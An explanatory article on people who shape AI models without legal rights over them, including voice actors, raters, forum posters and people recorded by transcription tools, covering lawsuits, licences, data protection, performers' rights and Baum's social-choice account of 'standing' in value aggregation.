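# Contributors without legal standing in AI training and value aggregation

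## Who the contributors are and what standing means

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from text that people wrote, and a speech model learns from recordings of people talking. Developers also pay people to write example answers and to grade what a model produces. A contributor to a model is anyone whose traits, speech, writing or labour helped shape it in one of these ways. Few contributors have a legally enforceable right over the finished model. Law and social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's views into one decision, both bear on whether contributors should have such a right and whether their views should count when developers choose a model's values. Writers in the two fields use "standing" to mean different things.

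### Four contributors

Gayanne Potter is a Scottish voiceover artist. In 2021 she recorded speech for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish text-to-speech company, understanding that it would be used in accessibility and e-learning products. Two years later a friend sent her a link to "Iona", a synthetic Scottish voice on ReadSpeaker's website, and in 2025 the train operator ScotRail began to use Iona for onboard announcements. In the BBC's *'Stop using my voice'*, Potter said she was certain the voice was hers and asked ScotRail to take it off the trains. Brady reported for the radio station LBC that she had signed over her rights in the recordings on what she called standard terms. She argues that she could not have consented to a kind of AI that did not yet exist in its present form. According to Claridge (2025), in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*, her contract did allow her voice to be sold for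 AI purposes, though she had not known this.

Ricardo Levario had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade when a recruiter found him in 2023. He joined GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies workers to assess Google's AI products. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that he graded chatbot answers, rewrote them, and drafted detailed instructions for training. Pay started at $16 an hour for raters and $20 for "super raters" like Levario, who usually hold advanced degrees. Google says the raters are Hitachi's employees and that Hitachi is responsible for their working conditions. People who do this work, or who label data more generally, are called annotators.

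Forum posters are harder to identify. Developers collect public text in bulk, from web crawls such as Common Crawl and curated collections such as The Pile, and do not contact the people who wrote it. Someone who once explained on a public forum how to bleed a radiator may have helped to shape several models without knowing it. The influence of people who post online became visible in 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it. A persistent minority taught it to produce obscenities. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) discusses the case in some detail and treats it as a failure of design. Unlike most forum posters, who write for each other, Tay's users were writing to the chatbot, and some were trying to change it.

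The fourth contributor is someone who merely took part in a conversation. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued Otter.ai, which makes software that transcribes online meetings, after realising that it had recorded a confidential conversation of his. According to its privacy policy, the company trains on users' transcripts if they tick a box to allow it. Michigan Public's *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* (2025) reports his lawyers' objection that the software does not by default ask the other people in the meeting for permission. The same problem arises in interviews. A Politico correspondent used Otter to record a Uyghur human rights activist and realised only afterwards that the company shares user data with third parties. Otter says its tools have processed more than a billion meetings.

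### Where each contribution enters a model

Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* divides the training of a large language model into three stages. In the first, developers have the model predict pieces of a huge body of raw text, and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, whenever it predicts badly. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct predictions are already in it. Forum posts are used at this stage, and transcripts of conversations can be too. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the model learns what a good answer looks like from examples that people have written or labelled. A rewritten answer like Levario's is well suited to this stage.

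The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. A rater reads a prompt and ranks several possible answers. Developers use many of these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate new answers. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The chatbot's eventual answers reflect the raters' averaged preferences but need not contain any of the raters' own sentences.

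Privacy International places the human labour in the second and third of the three stages, but Yang (2026) notes that workers also categorise, label and moderate material before a model can learn from it. Not every rating ends up in training, either. Google told the journalist Varsha Bansal that its raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to her Guardian report, which appears in the blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). This seems to conflict with Fraizer's account of Levario drafting instructions for training. Both can be true, since one person may do several tasks and a company may use some ratings only to test a product. A job title is therefore weak evidence of how a rater's work affected a model.

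A text-to-speech model learns to turn written words into sound by imitating recordings like Potter's, so people who know her may recognise the result. A transcription model turns sound into text. One caller's voice is a tiny part of what it learns from, and nobody is likely to hear that caller in the product. Otter says that it "de-identifies" audio before training on it, but Brewer's lawyers doubt that this removes confidential details or keeps speakers anonymous. Companies still have an obvious reason to use such recordings, because the easiest data to obtain is whatever already flows through the product, as the law firm ZwillGen observes in *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026).

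### Two meanings of standing

Lawyers use "standing" narrowly, to mean the capacity to bring a case at all. In a US federal court a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, and Otter argued that the people suing it had suffered none. Miller (2026) reports in *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation* that the judge was "not persuaded". A broader sense matters more for contributors, in which a person has legal standing if she holds a right over the use of her contribution that a court would enforce. Brewer may have standing in the narrow sense, to sue over the recording of his conversation, and still have no power over a speech model trained on it.

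Baum borrows the term "standing" from law but uses it to mean having one's ethical views included in value aggregation. Value aggregation combines many people's judgments or preferences into one standard that guides a model. He argues that anyone who builds such a system has to make three choices: who has standing, how to find out what those people think (measurement), and how to combine their views into one (aggregation).

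His running example is the driverless car. Suppose a car learns how fast to drive from its occupants. Fast driving saves them time but exposes everyone else to the exhaust. By having the car learn only from its occupants, the designers have given them standing and withheld it from everyone else, whether or not the designers thought of it that way.

The way people's values are measured also affects the result. Baum imagines an environmentalist who happens to drive fast. Her car's record of her driving would suggest that she wants speed, while her answers to a questionnaire from the car would suggest that she wants to save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and both have some claim to capture her real view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The discount rates in those studies ran from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than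 present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worth nothing. Some of that spread comes from what the researchers asked about, such as money or health, but he thinks much of it comes from how they asked.

Aggregation can go wrong even when everyone's views are clear. If three people rank three options, the first might rank them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no option beats both of the others. This is Condorcet's paradox. Real systems resolve such conflicts by adopting a rule, and the choice of rule affects the result. The chatbot Tay adjusted itself a little with each exchange, so the people who wrote to it most often had the most influence. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have produced a better-behaved Tay.

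Baum argues that a designer cannot avoid the three choices by handing them to the public or to the AI, because the choices determine what "the public's view" is. To ask people who should count, someone must already have decided which people to ask. Women in the United States and elsewhere, for example, first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) describes trying to avoid this prior decision as circular reasoning. The same problem arises under coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI would work out what people would want if they were as smart as the AI itself. Its builders would still have to decide whose wants it should start from, and whether to imagine those people reflecting alone or arguing with each other. A designer who gives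 up on aggregation and writes in her own moral views gives standing only to herself.

This seems right about where any procedure has to begin, but it is less certain how much the beginning matters. An electorate can widen itself, as all-male electorates did, so a bad first choice need not be permanent. Where people already agree, the rule for combining their views makes no difference, as Baum grants. The discount rates suggest that the choice of method could change the result a great deal on some questions, but they come from studies of people. Baum noted in 2024 that few AI systems built to aggregate a society's values were in operation, and that most of those were for research. His argument shows that someone decides who counts, and that the decision can happen by accident, but it leaves open whether contributors in particular should be the ones who count. Microsoft, for example, does not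 seem to have designed Tay with any theory of ethics in mind, yet it gave standing to Twitter users.

A contributor can have one kind of standing without the other. Tay's users shaped what the chatbot said but had no legally enforceable right over it. Potter would be the reverse case if she won, because a court order stopping the use of Iona would not give her a say in how a chatbot answers a moral question.

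### Rights that stop short of the model

Most contributors without legal standing still have some rights. Levario could claim his wages. People who write forum posts generally own the copyright in them, subject to whatever licence they gave the site. In August 2026 a federal court let the main wiretapping and privacy claims against Otter go ahead (Baird Holm, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, 2026). A Tokyo court has recognised a right in one's own voice, in a case an anime actor brought against a TikTok account over an AI clone (Yamaguchi, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, 2026).

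These rights cover hours of work, a piece of writing, a private conversation, or an imitation of a voice in a video, but not the trained model. Contributors usually have no right to have the model withdrawn or retrained, take a share of what it earns, or change how it behaves. This is partly because, once training ends, the developer holds weights that work without the original post or recording, and deleting the original does not change them.

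The word "usually" is needed because people are testing the boundary in court. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over the alleged use of their voices to develop AI systems, and that both companies asked judges in the summer of 2026 to dismiss the cases.

Contributors who complain may want different things. Some want control over use, meaning the power to refuse, to set conditions, or to have their voice or text removed. Others want payment or credit by name. Still others want a say in the model's behaviour, so that their views count when someone decides what it should refuse or which answer is better. A contributor can influence a model without having a say in it. Levario's grades may well have had some effect on Google's models, but nobody had to take his opinion into account, and a rater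 who follows a company's instructions may be passing on the company's values rather than his own.

His case shows that meeting one of these interests need not meet the others. He was paid modestly, but the wage did not entitle him to take back his rewritten answers or to vote on how a Google chatbot should behave. A better wage would have served only one of his three interests, and it would not have helped Potter while she wanted her voice off the trains. In December 2025 ScotRail introduced a new synthetic voice, built from 18 studio sessions with Vannessa Sloan, a member of its staff. Sloan knew what she was recording for, and ScotRail publicly named her as the voice, so she had credit and an initial choice about the use, which is more than Potter had. Whether Sloan could later withdraw her voice would depend on what she signed.

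## Where legal claims end for forum posters, people transcribed and annotators

### A forum post and its licence

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes something original, and most forum posts meet the low standard of originality. In 2026, a federal court refused to treat scraped excerpts from Reddit as too short to protect. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the rule against copyright in short phrases covers names and slogans of up to four words, not passages of several sentences. Someone who explains in a forum post how to bleed a radiator therefore probably owns the copyright in her explanation. That copyright covers her wording but not the method, so a model that has learned only the method has taken nothing that copyright protects.

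By posting, she also gave the site a licence. Reddit is a useful example because it publishes its terms and sells access to its posts. Under the user agreement that took effect on 1 July 2026, users grant Reddit a "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable license", as quoted on the blog of Redact, which makes software for deleting old posts. "Royalty-free" means that Reddit owes the writer nothing, and "irrevocable" means that she cannot take the licence back. Because the licence is "sublicensable", Reddit can pass the permission on to an AI developer, and the agreement lists AI training as an example of a permitted use. The Stack noted in 2024 that Reddit was revising its terms just as news of a training deal emerged.

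Reddit has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, but no user has a legal claim to any of the money. PPC Land reports that Reddit had $36 million in "other revenue" in the last quarter of 2025, mostly from data licensing, out of total revenue of about $726 million. Reddit's accounts for that year show another $143.7 million still to come under long-term contracts, mainly for content. If the quarter's $36 million were shared equally among the more than 100 million people who use the site each day, each would get less than 36 cents, though prolific posters might deserve more.

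### Registration and fair use

A developer that copied posts without asking Reddit cannot rely on this licence. The writer still owns her copyright and could in theory sue, but if hers is an American work, US law requires her to register it with the Copyright Office first. To claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, she generally has to have registered before the copying began or within three months of publication. Hardly anyone registers forum posts. If she registered late, she could still sue for her actual loss or the developer's profits from the copying, but for one post about radiators either sum would be close to nothing.

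The developer would then plead fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both decided in 2025, two federal judges in California accepted the defence for training language models on books. Neither ruling dealt in substance with what the models produced, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes, because the authors had not claimed that the chatbots' answers resembled their books.

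A federal appeals court rejected the fair use defence in September 2026, on rather different facts. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine with the help of headnotes from Westlaw, a rival service. Headnotes are short statements of the points of law in a judgment, written by editors at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that the headnotes were original and that Ross's use of them was unfair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a very similar purpose. Ross's engine only retrieved passages from judges' opinions and composed no text. The ruling may not help a forum poster much, because she sells nothing that a chatbot could replace. The site that hosts her posts could lose business to a chatbot, but it does not own the copyright in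 them.

The question remains open for generative models. In late October 2026 the judge in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that the first trial over Meta's alleged book piracy will begin on 3 May 2027.

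The European Union has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material. It lets commercial developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right, for example in a machine-readable form. In *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Jensen (2026) objects that rightsholders have to opt out and receive no payment under the exception. He also notes that scholars dispute whether it covers generative AI. Opting out is harder still for forum posters, because the site controls the machine-readable signals on its pages.

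### Whom the Anthropic settlement pays

The *Bartz* judge did not extend fair use to the pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, on terms set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. The list of eligible works has 482,460 titles, and owners had claimed 91.3% of them by mid-April. The payment is the same for every work, so nobody had to work out how much any book had contributed to a model.

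A book qualifies for payment only if it has an ISBN or ASIN, the identifying numbers that booksellers and Amazon use. Its owner must also have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. A forum post has no ISBN and almost certainly no registration. The money goes to whoever owns the right to reproduce the work, so an author and a publisher often share it.

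Writers with unregistered books objected to these limits, and several Italian publishers asked the judge to widen the list, but she overruled them all. People outside the class have no standing to object to a settlement, and the agreement leaves their claims intact. This is legally correct, but an unregistered author still has to sue alone and without statutory damages.

According to the order, Anthropic told the court that neither collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. This casts doubt on Fortune's (2026) description of the payments as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. If Anthropic's statement is true, the money mostly compensates authors for how Anthropic obtained their books, and the settlement is weak evidence that contributors can expect payment for training itself. However, the owners did give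 up their claims over past training on the listed works, and Anthropic presumably thought that was worth something.

Some objectors asked that Anthropic delete its models, credit sources in Claude's answers, or stop training on scanned books. The judge found that these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic has to destroy its pirated copies but does not have to retrain any models.

### Reddit's own lawsuits

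Reddit has sued companies that took posts without paying it. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that the company's bots had scraped the site to train Claude. As a non-exclusive licensee, Reddit cannot sue over copyright in its users' posts, so it instead claimed breach of contract, unjust enrichment, unfair competition, and interference with its servers and with its user contracts.

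Anthropic had the case moved to a federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. Federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that merely duplicate it. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed with Anthropic and sent the case back on 30 March 2026, because each claim had an extra element, such as breaking the site's access rules. On the claim about users' contracts, she took Reddit to be defending its users' privacy rights, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that the order decides only which court will hear the case, and that Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on their merits. Parts of the order nonetheless read as if Reddit had already proved its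 case.

Reddit's other suit is against SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, an AI answer engine that allegedly used the tool to collect Reddit excerpts from Google's search results. Here Reddit relies on a federal ban on getting around technical locks on copyrighted material. Loeb & Loeb report that the court has let most of those claims proceed. The court gave weight to Reddit's feature for deleting posts in finding that the company had suffered a real injury. Users write more candidly about addiction or fertility when they know they can delete a post, and scrapers undermine that assurance.

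The court dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, holding that copyright law preempted them. A New York judge had already ruled the same way on an unjust enrichment claim in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a publisher's suit over training. He also ruled that a crawler does not break a technical lock by ignoring robots.txt, the file websites use to ask bots to stay away (Sookman, 2025).

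Under these rulings, an individual poster would struggle to bring a claim. Reddit's claims survived in California because Reddit has access rules and can allege that Anthropic broke them. A poster has no agreement with the scraper. Her complaint would be that a company copied her words and profited from them, and copyright law preempts that kind of claim. She also cannot sue for copyright infringement until she registers the post. She might be able to sue under the ban on breaking technical locks, since the court in the SerpApi case read it as allowing claims by people other than copyright owners, but she would still have to show that she herself was injured.

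If Reddit won, its users would receive no money, because damages would go to Reddit and the licence users grant it is royalty-free. They might gain some control, since Reddit could make developers that have to buy access accept conditions, including respect for deletions. Even then, a deletion would come too late for any model already trained on the post. A win would do little for users who object to AI training altogether, because Reddit wants developers to pay for the posts rather than stop using them.

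### Who owns spoken words

Someone who speaks in a meeting usually has a weaker property claim than someone who writes a post. The US Copyright Act protects a work only once its author, or someone the author has authorized, has fixed it in a lasting form such as a recording. If another participant records a conversation without permission, the speaker normally gets no federal copyright in what she said. State law has not provided that protection either. In 1968 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Ernest Hemingway's estate over a memoir that quoted his conversations at length, partly because Hemingway had never indicated that he wanted to control the use of his remarks.

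British law gives speakers more protection. A recording by anyone, with or without permission, is enough for copyright to arise in the words, and the speaker counts as their author. She would still have to show that her words were original enough, and a few remarks about a budget may not be. Performers have separate rights in recordings, but people in a meeting are not normally performing.

### What wiretap law adds

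A privacy claim does not depend on who owns the words. The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting a conversation unless one party consents, and even then forbids it if the interceptor intends to commit a crime or another legal wrong. California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. Transcription companies argue that they are only a tool their customers use, like a tape recorder, so the cases often depend on whether the company counts as a third party.

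A court can treat an AI vendor as separate from the business it serves if the vendor trains on customers' conversations. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer of the pizza chain Domino's sued the company whose AI had taken her telephone order. According to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the court declined to treat ConverseNow as a mere extension of Domino's because she had plausibly alleged that it used callers' data to improve its own services.

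Judge Eumi Lee reasoned similarly in the Otter.ai litigation in August 2026. Baird Holm explains that the plaintiffs could argue that Otter was an eavesdropper because they had plausibly alleged that it kept conversations for its own purposes, including developing models. The wiretap claims survived, as did claims under Illinois's law on biometric data such as voiceprints. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she dismissed the computer-hacking claims but let the plaintiffs amend them. Several plaintiffs also failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

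If the plaintiffs win, they can expect damages, but Otter could still train on conversations whose participants had agreed. Its privacy policy makes customers responsible for getting that agreement. ZwillGen notes that the plaintiffs also object to how long Otter keeps the data. The policy allows storage for as long as Otter's purposes require, and one of those purposes is training, which has no obvious end.

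Similar suits are multiplying, and most concern consent. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a SoundHound voice agent. She was told that the call would be recorded, but not that an AI company would keep it to improve its models. Another suit concerns Granola, a notetaker that captures sound directly from the user's computer, so no visible bot joins the meeting. On some plans, Granola allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, and participants without an account cannot opt out.

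In July 2026 a court dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini assistant because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed, or any concrete harm. They have since amended their complaint. In September a judge dismissed a voiceprint case against Meta because the plaintiff had agreed to the company's use of his data when he opened his account, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. A person recorded by someone else's AI notetaker has accepted no terms, so she may have a better claim than the customer who switched it on.

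### European data protection and the trained model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to giving contributors control. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including a recording of her voice or a post under her username, whoever owns the copyright. A company needs a legal basis to use such data. If it relies on "legitimate interests" instead of consent, the person can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. She can also ask for a copy of her data and, in some circumstances, its erasure, and she does not have to register anything to use these rights.

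The right to object gives limited protection. In May 2025 an appeals court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users, accepting in emergency proceedings that the company had a legitimate interest. Users could still opt out, but only those who acted before Meta collected their posts could be sure of keeping them out of the training data.

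Timing matters because each batch of training examples slightly changes all the model's weights, starting from where the previous batch left them. After many thousands of steps, no single weight holds one person's data. The developer also couldn't save the change that person's recording caused and subtract it later, because every later step would have been slightly different without the recording.

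The only sure way to remove her influence is to retrain the model without her data, which is very expensive for a large model. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, which adjust the finished weights so that the model behaves as if it had been trained without certain data. Verifying that these methods have worked is hard. A company can also filter a person's name out of a chatbot's answers, but this does not change the weights.

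Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not store any, so a person's rights would cover only the system's inputs and outputs. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded instead that regulators must judge each model by how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. The Board's view seems better founded, since some models can repeat passages of their training data word for word. Under that view, though, a speaker who wants a model changed may first need technical evidence that few individuals could produce.

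The Board added that a regulator may in some cases order a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission had already required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' pictures. In both systems a contributor can complain, but the regulator decides whether to order deletion.

If a company can no longer tell whose voice is in a recording, the GDPR excuses it from most requests for access or erasure, unless the speaker supplies information that identifies her. If the data is truly anonymous, the regulation does not apply at all. If Otter's de-identification of audio before training works as described, it would protect speakers from exposure but also leave them with less say over how their speech is used.

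### Annotators and the contracts they sign

The Ross case involved annotators too. Ross hired LegalEase Solutions to produce about 25,000 training memos, and LegalEase used a subcontractor for some of the work. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages from judges' opinions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant" according to how well they answered it. The drafters often based their questions on Westlaw headnotes, and Thomson Reuters sued over that copying. Neither the drafters nor the editors who had written the headnotes were parties to the case. Montgomery-Reeves records that Thomson Reuters owns the copyright and had trained its own AI search tool on the editors' work. The court had to decide which company could use the headnotes, and it had no claim before it from the people who wrote the training material.

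This follows from ordinary ownership rules. In the United States, an employer owns what its employees write as part of their job. Freelancers own their work unless they sign it away, so companies that use freelance annotators have them sign over their rights. Amazon wrote two such clauses into the participation agreement for Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks. The first treats a worker's output as made for hire, which makes the customer its legal author. The second transfers to the customer any rights the first doesn't cover. Ricardo Levario's rewritten chatbot answers were probably original enough for copyright, but his employer would have owned them from the start.

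It is doubtful that copyright protects a bare rating. In *CDN v. Kapes* (1999), an American appeals court held that a publisher's estimates of coin prices were original because they reflected skill and judgment, and a rating reflects judgment too. But a rater choosing between answer A and answer B can express a preference in only two or three ways, and under the doctrine of merger, copyright does not protect an expression when the idea behind it can be expressed in so few ways. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit got merger wrong when it protected Westlaw's headnotes. Even if the court was right, a click contains much less expression than a headnote, which is at least a written statement of a legal point.

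Raters would gain little even if courts did protect ratings, because their contracts would transfer the new right to the customer. Rights under European data protection law are harder to sign away. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice treated an examiner's comments on a script as information about both the examiner and the candidate. By the same reasoning, a rater's grades might be his personal data. He could then ask to see them, but he would face the same obstacles as anyone else if he asked to have them removed from a model.

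Confidentiality terms mainly affect credit. Annotation contracts often forbid workers from naming the client or describing the tasks, so an annotator may not be able to say on her CV that she helped train a well-known chatbot. She may not even know which model her ratings went into, which makes it hard to bring any claim about it. The public knows how LegalEase's drafters graded passages only because Thomson Reuters went to court.

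Wage law is the annotator's most dependable protection. An employee can sue for unpaid hours, and a contractor can argue that she is really an employee and claim the minimum wage. Courts base the award on the time she worked, not on what the company earns from the model. Once the employer has paid for those hours, wage law gives her no further claim.

| Group | Possible right | Usual holder | Point of failure |
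|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posters | Copyright in the post | The writer | Licence to the platform; no registration; possible fair use |
| Forum posters | Claims over breach of a site's access rules | The platform | The writer has no agreement with the scraper |
| People transcribed | Copyright in spoken words | Often nobody in the US; the speaker in the UK | No authorised recording, or too little originality |
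| People transcribed | Wiretap and privacy claims | The speaker | Consent defeats the claim; damages do not reach the model |
| People transcribed | Erasure and objection under the GDPR | The speaker | De-identified data; no practical way to remove one person from the weights |
| Annotators | Copyright in written answers | The employer or client | Employment rules or an assignment clause |
| Annotators | Copyright in ratings | Possibly nobody | Too little expression; the contract would transfer any right |
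| Annotators | Wages | The worker | Covers hours worked, not the model |

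## What performers' rights cover and whom they pay

Performers have stronger rights than forum posters, annotators or people who speak in transcribed meetings. A singer or actor usually performs words someone else wrote, so copyright law does not treat her as the author. But since 1961, a series of treaties has given performers rights in their own performances. Lawyers call these neighbouring rights because they are close to copyright but not part of it.

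### Why performers received rights of their own

Before recording existed, anyone who wanted another performance had to hire someone. With records, radio and sound film, a dance hall could play one band's record every night, and cinemas dismissed the musicians who had accompanied silent films. Performers' unions asked for rights over recordings, but authors' societies feared that a second group of claimants would reduce the royalties of writers and composers. Governments settled on narrower rights for performers that left authors' rights intact.

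The Rome Convention of 1961 lets people who perform literary or artistic works prevent others from broadcasting or recording their live performances without consent. They can also stop someone from copying a recording for a purpose other than the one they agreed to, which would be useful against AI training if contracts did not so often define the purpose broadly. Performers cannot forbid broadcasters from playing commercial records, but the convention requires broadcasters to pay equitable remuneration, unless a country declines to apply this rule. An actor who agrees to appear in a film loses her rights under the convention in that performance.

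In 1996, governments negotiated the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty at the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO) to adapt performers' rights to the internet. The treaty, which covers only sound, gives performers exclusive rights over four main acts. Others need a singer's permission to record her concert, copy the recording, sell or give away physical copies (distribution), or put the recording online where people can play it whenever they like (making available). The treaty also entitles her to a credit and lets her object to changes that would harm her reputation.

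The Beijing Treaty of 2012, in force since 2020, gives screen performers similar rights. A country may transfer those rights to the film's producer once an actor agrees to appear, unless the contract says otherwise, but it may also let the actor keep a right to payment. Britain had not yet ratified the treaty, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Performers’ rights in the age of generative AI*. The United States never joined the Rome Convention. Musicians and singers there can share in the copyright of a sound recording but usually sign it over to a record company. Film actors there generally have no separate right in their performances.

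### From a recording to an imitation

Suppose a developer wants a model that sings like a particular soprano. The developer first copies her recordings onto its computers. Performers' rights cover copying, so the developer needs permission from whoever now holds the right, unless an exception applies.

Training then adjusts the model's weights, and courts disagree about whether weights can count as a copy. In November 2025 a London judge held that Stability AI's image model did not contain copies of Getty's photographs. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics by memorising them.

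Finally, the model sings a song that the soprano has never performed. Nobody has copied any of her recordings to make these sounds, so her right in her recordings does not cover them. The US Copyright Act expressly allows a new recording to imitate the sounds of an old one.

A developer may not need a performer's recordings if it can find somebody who sounds like her. In 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that one of ChatGPT's voices resembled hers, after she had refused to provide one. OpenAI said that the voice belonged to another actress and that it had not meant to imitate Johansson. If so, Johansson had no recording to base a claim on, and the other actress had presumably agreed to the use of hers.

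*Garcia v. Google* (2015) shows how little copyright offers an American actor, even when a film uses her actual performance. A producer paid Cindy Lee Garcia $500 for a small part in what she believed was an adventure film. He then dubbed over her five seconds on screen and put them in *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic video, so that she seemed to insult the Prophet Muhammad. She received death threats and tried to use copyright to make Google take the video off YouTube. An enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against her, holding that an actor's part in a film is not normally a separate work. It worried that a film with a large cast would otherwise be divided into many copyrights. The Beijing Treaty's right to object to harmful distortions is closer to what Garcia needed, because her complaint was about what the producer had made her appear to say.

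### Lehrman v. Lovo

Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, have brought the most informative American case on AI imitation so far. They sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. According to the complaint, people working for Lovo used pseudonyms to hire them through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, and repeatedly assured them that the recordings were for internal, academic or test purposes. Lovo then sold clones of their voices to subscribers under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors brought 16 claims, and in July 2025 Judge Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan decided which claims could go ahead.

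Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami explain in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* that most of the copyright claims failed. The judge held that copyright protects a particular recording, so a clone that produces new recordings does not infringe it, however similar they sound. He also dismissed the claim over training, but only because the complaint did not explain how training had infringed the actors' rights. He let the actors amend it, and told Lovo that it would then need to expand its one-sentence fair use defence considerably. Federal trademark law did not help the actors either, because their voices were the product itself, whereas the law can protect a celebrity whose voice suggests that she endorses a product.

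The actors' contract claim survived because messages on Fiverr can form a binding agreement even if one side uses a screen name. Sage's copyright claim over a recording of her real voice that Lovo had used in its marketing also survived. The judge also allowed claims under New York's consumer protection law, since Lovo had allegedly sold its subscribers rights it did not have.

The most important surviving claim rests on a New York statute that forbids using a person's name, picture or voice for trade without consent. Lovo argued that the actors had missed the one-year deadline for suing, but the judge answered that a model trained on their voices arguably replicates those voices again whenever it generates a clip. On this reasoning, the one-year period keeps restarting for as long as the clone is on sale, whereas the copying for training happened once. The statute also protects actors who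 aren't famous, unlike the Californian rule for widely known voices that Bette Midler relied on in 1988, when she won the right to sue Ford over an advertisement with a soundalike.

The statute helps only if the output still sounds like a particular person. If Lovo had blended thousands of voices into one that resembled nobody, Lehrman and Sage would probably have had to rely on their contract and the copying itself.

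Oetken was testing whether the allegations, if true, would support each claim, so he did not decide whether Lovo had done what the actors alleged. His ruling also left open whether training on a voice recording is fair use. Another court may answer that question in the book narrators' suits against Google and Meta.

### New rights against imitation

Denmark's government wants to stop people sharing realistic digital imitations of others without their consent. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year. The bill still needed parliament's approval then, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). Olson (2026), a lawyer, called it a law in the title of *Denmark's unique deepfake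 law* on 7 December, but the title is weak evidence that parliament has passed it.

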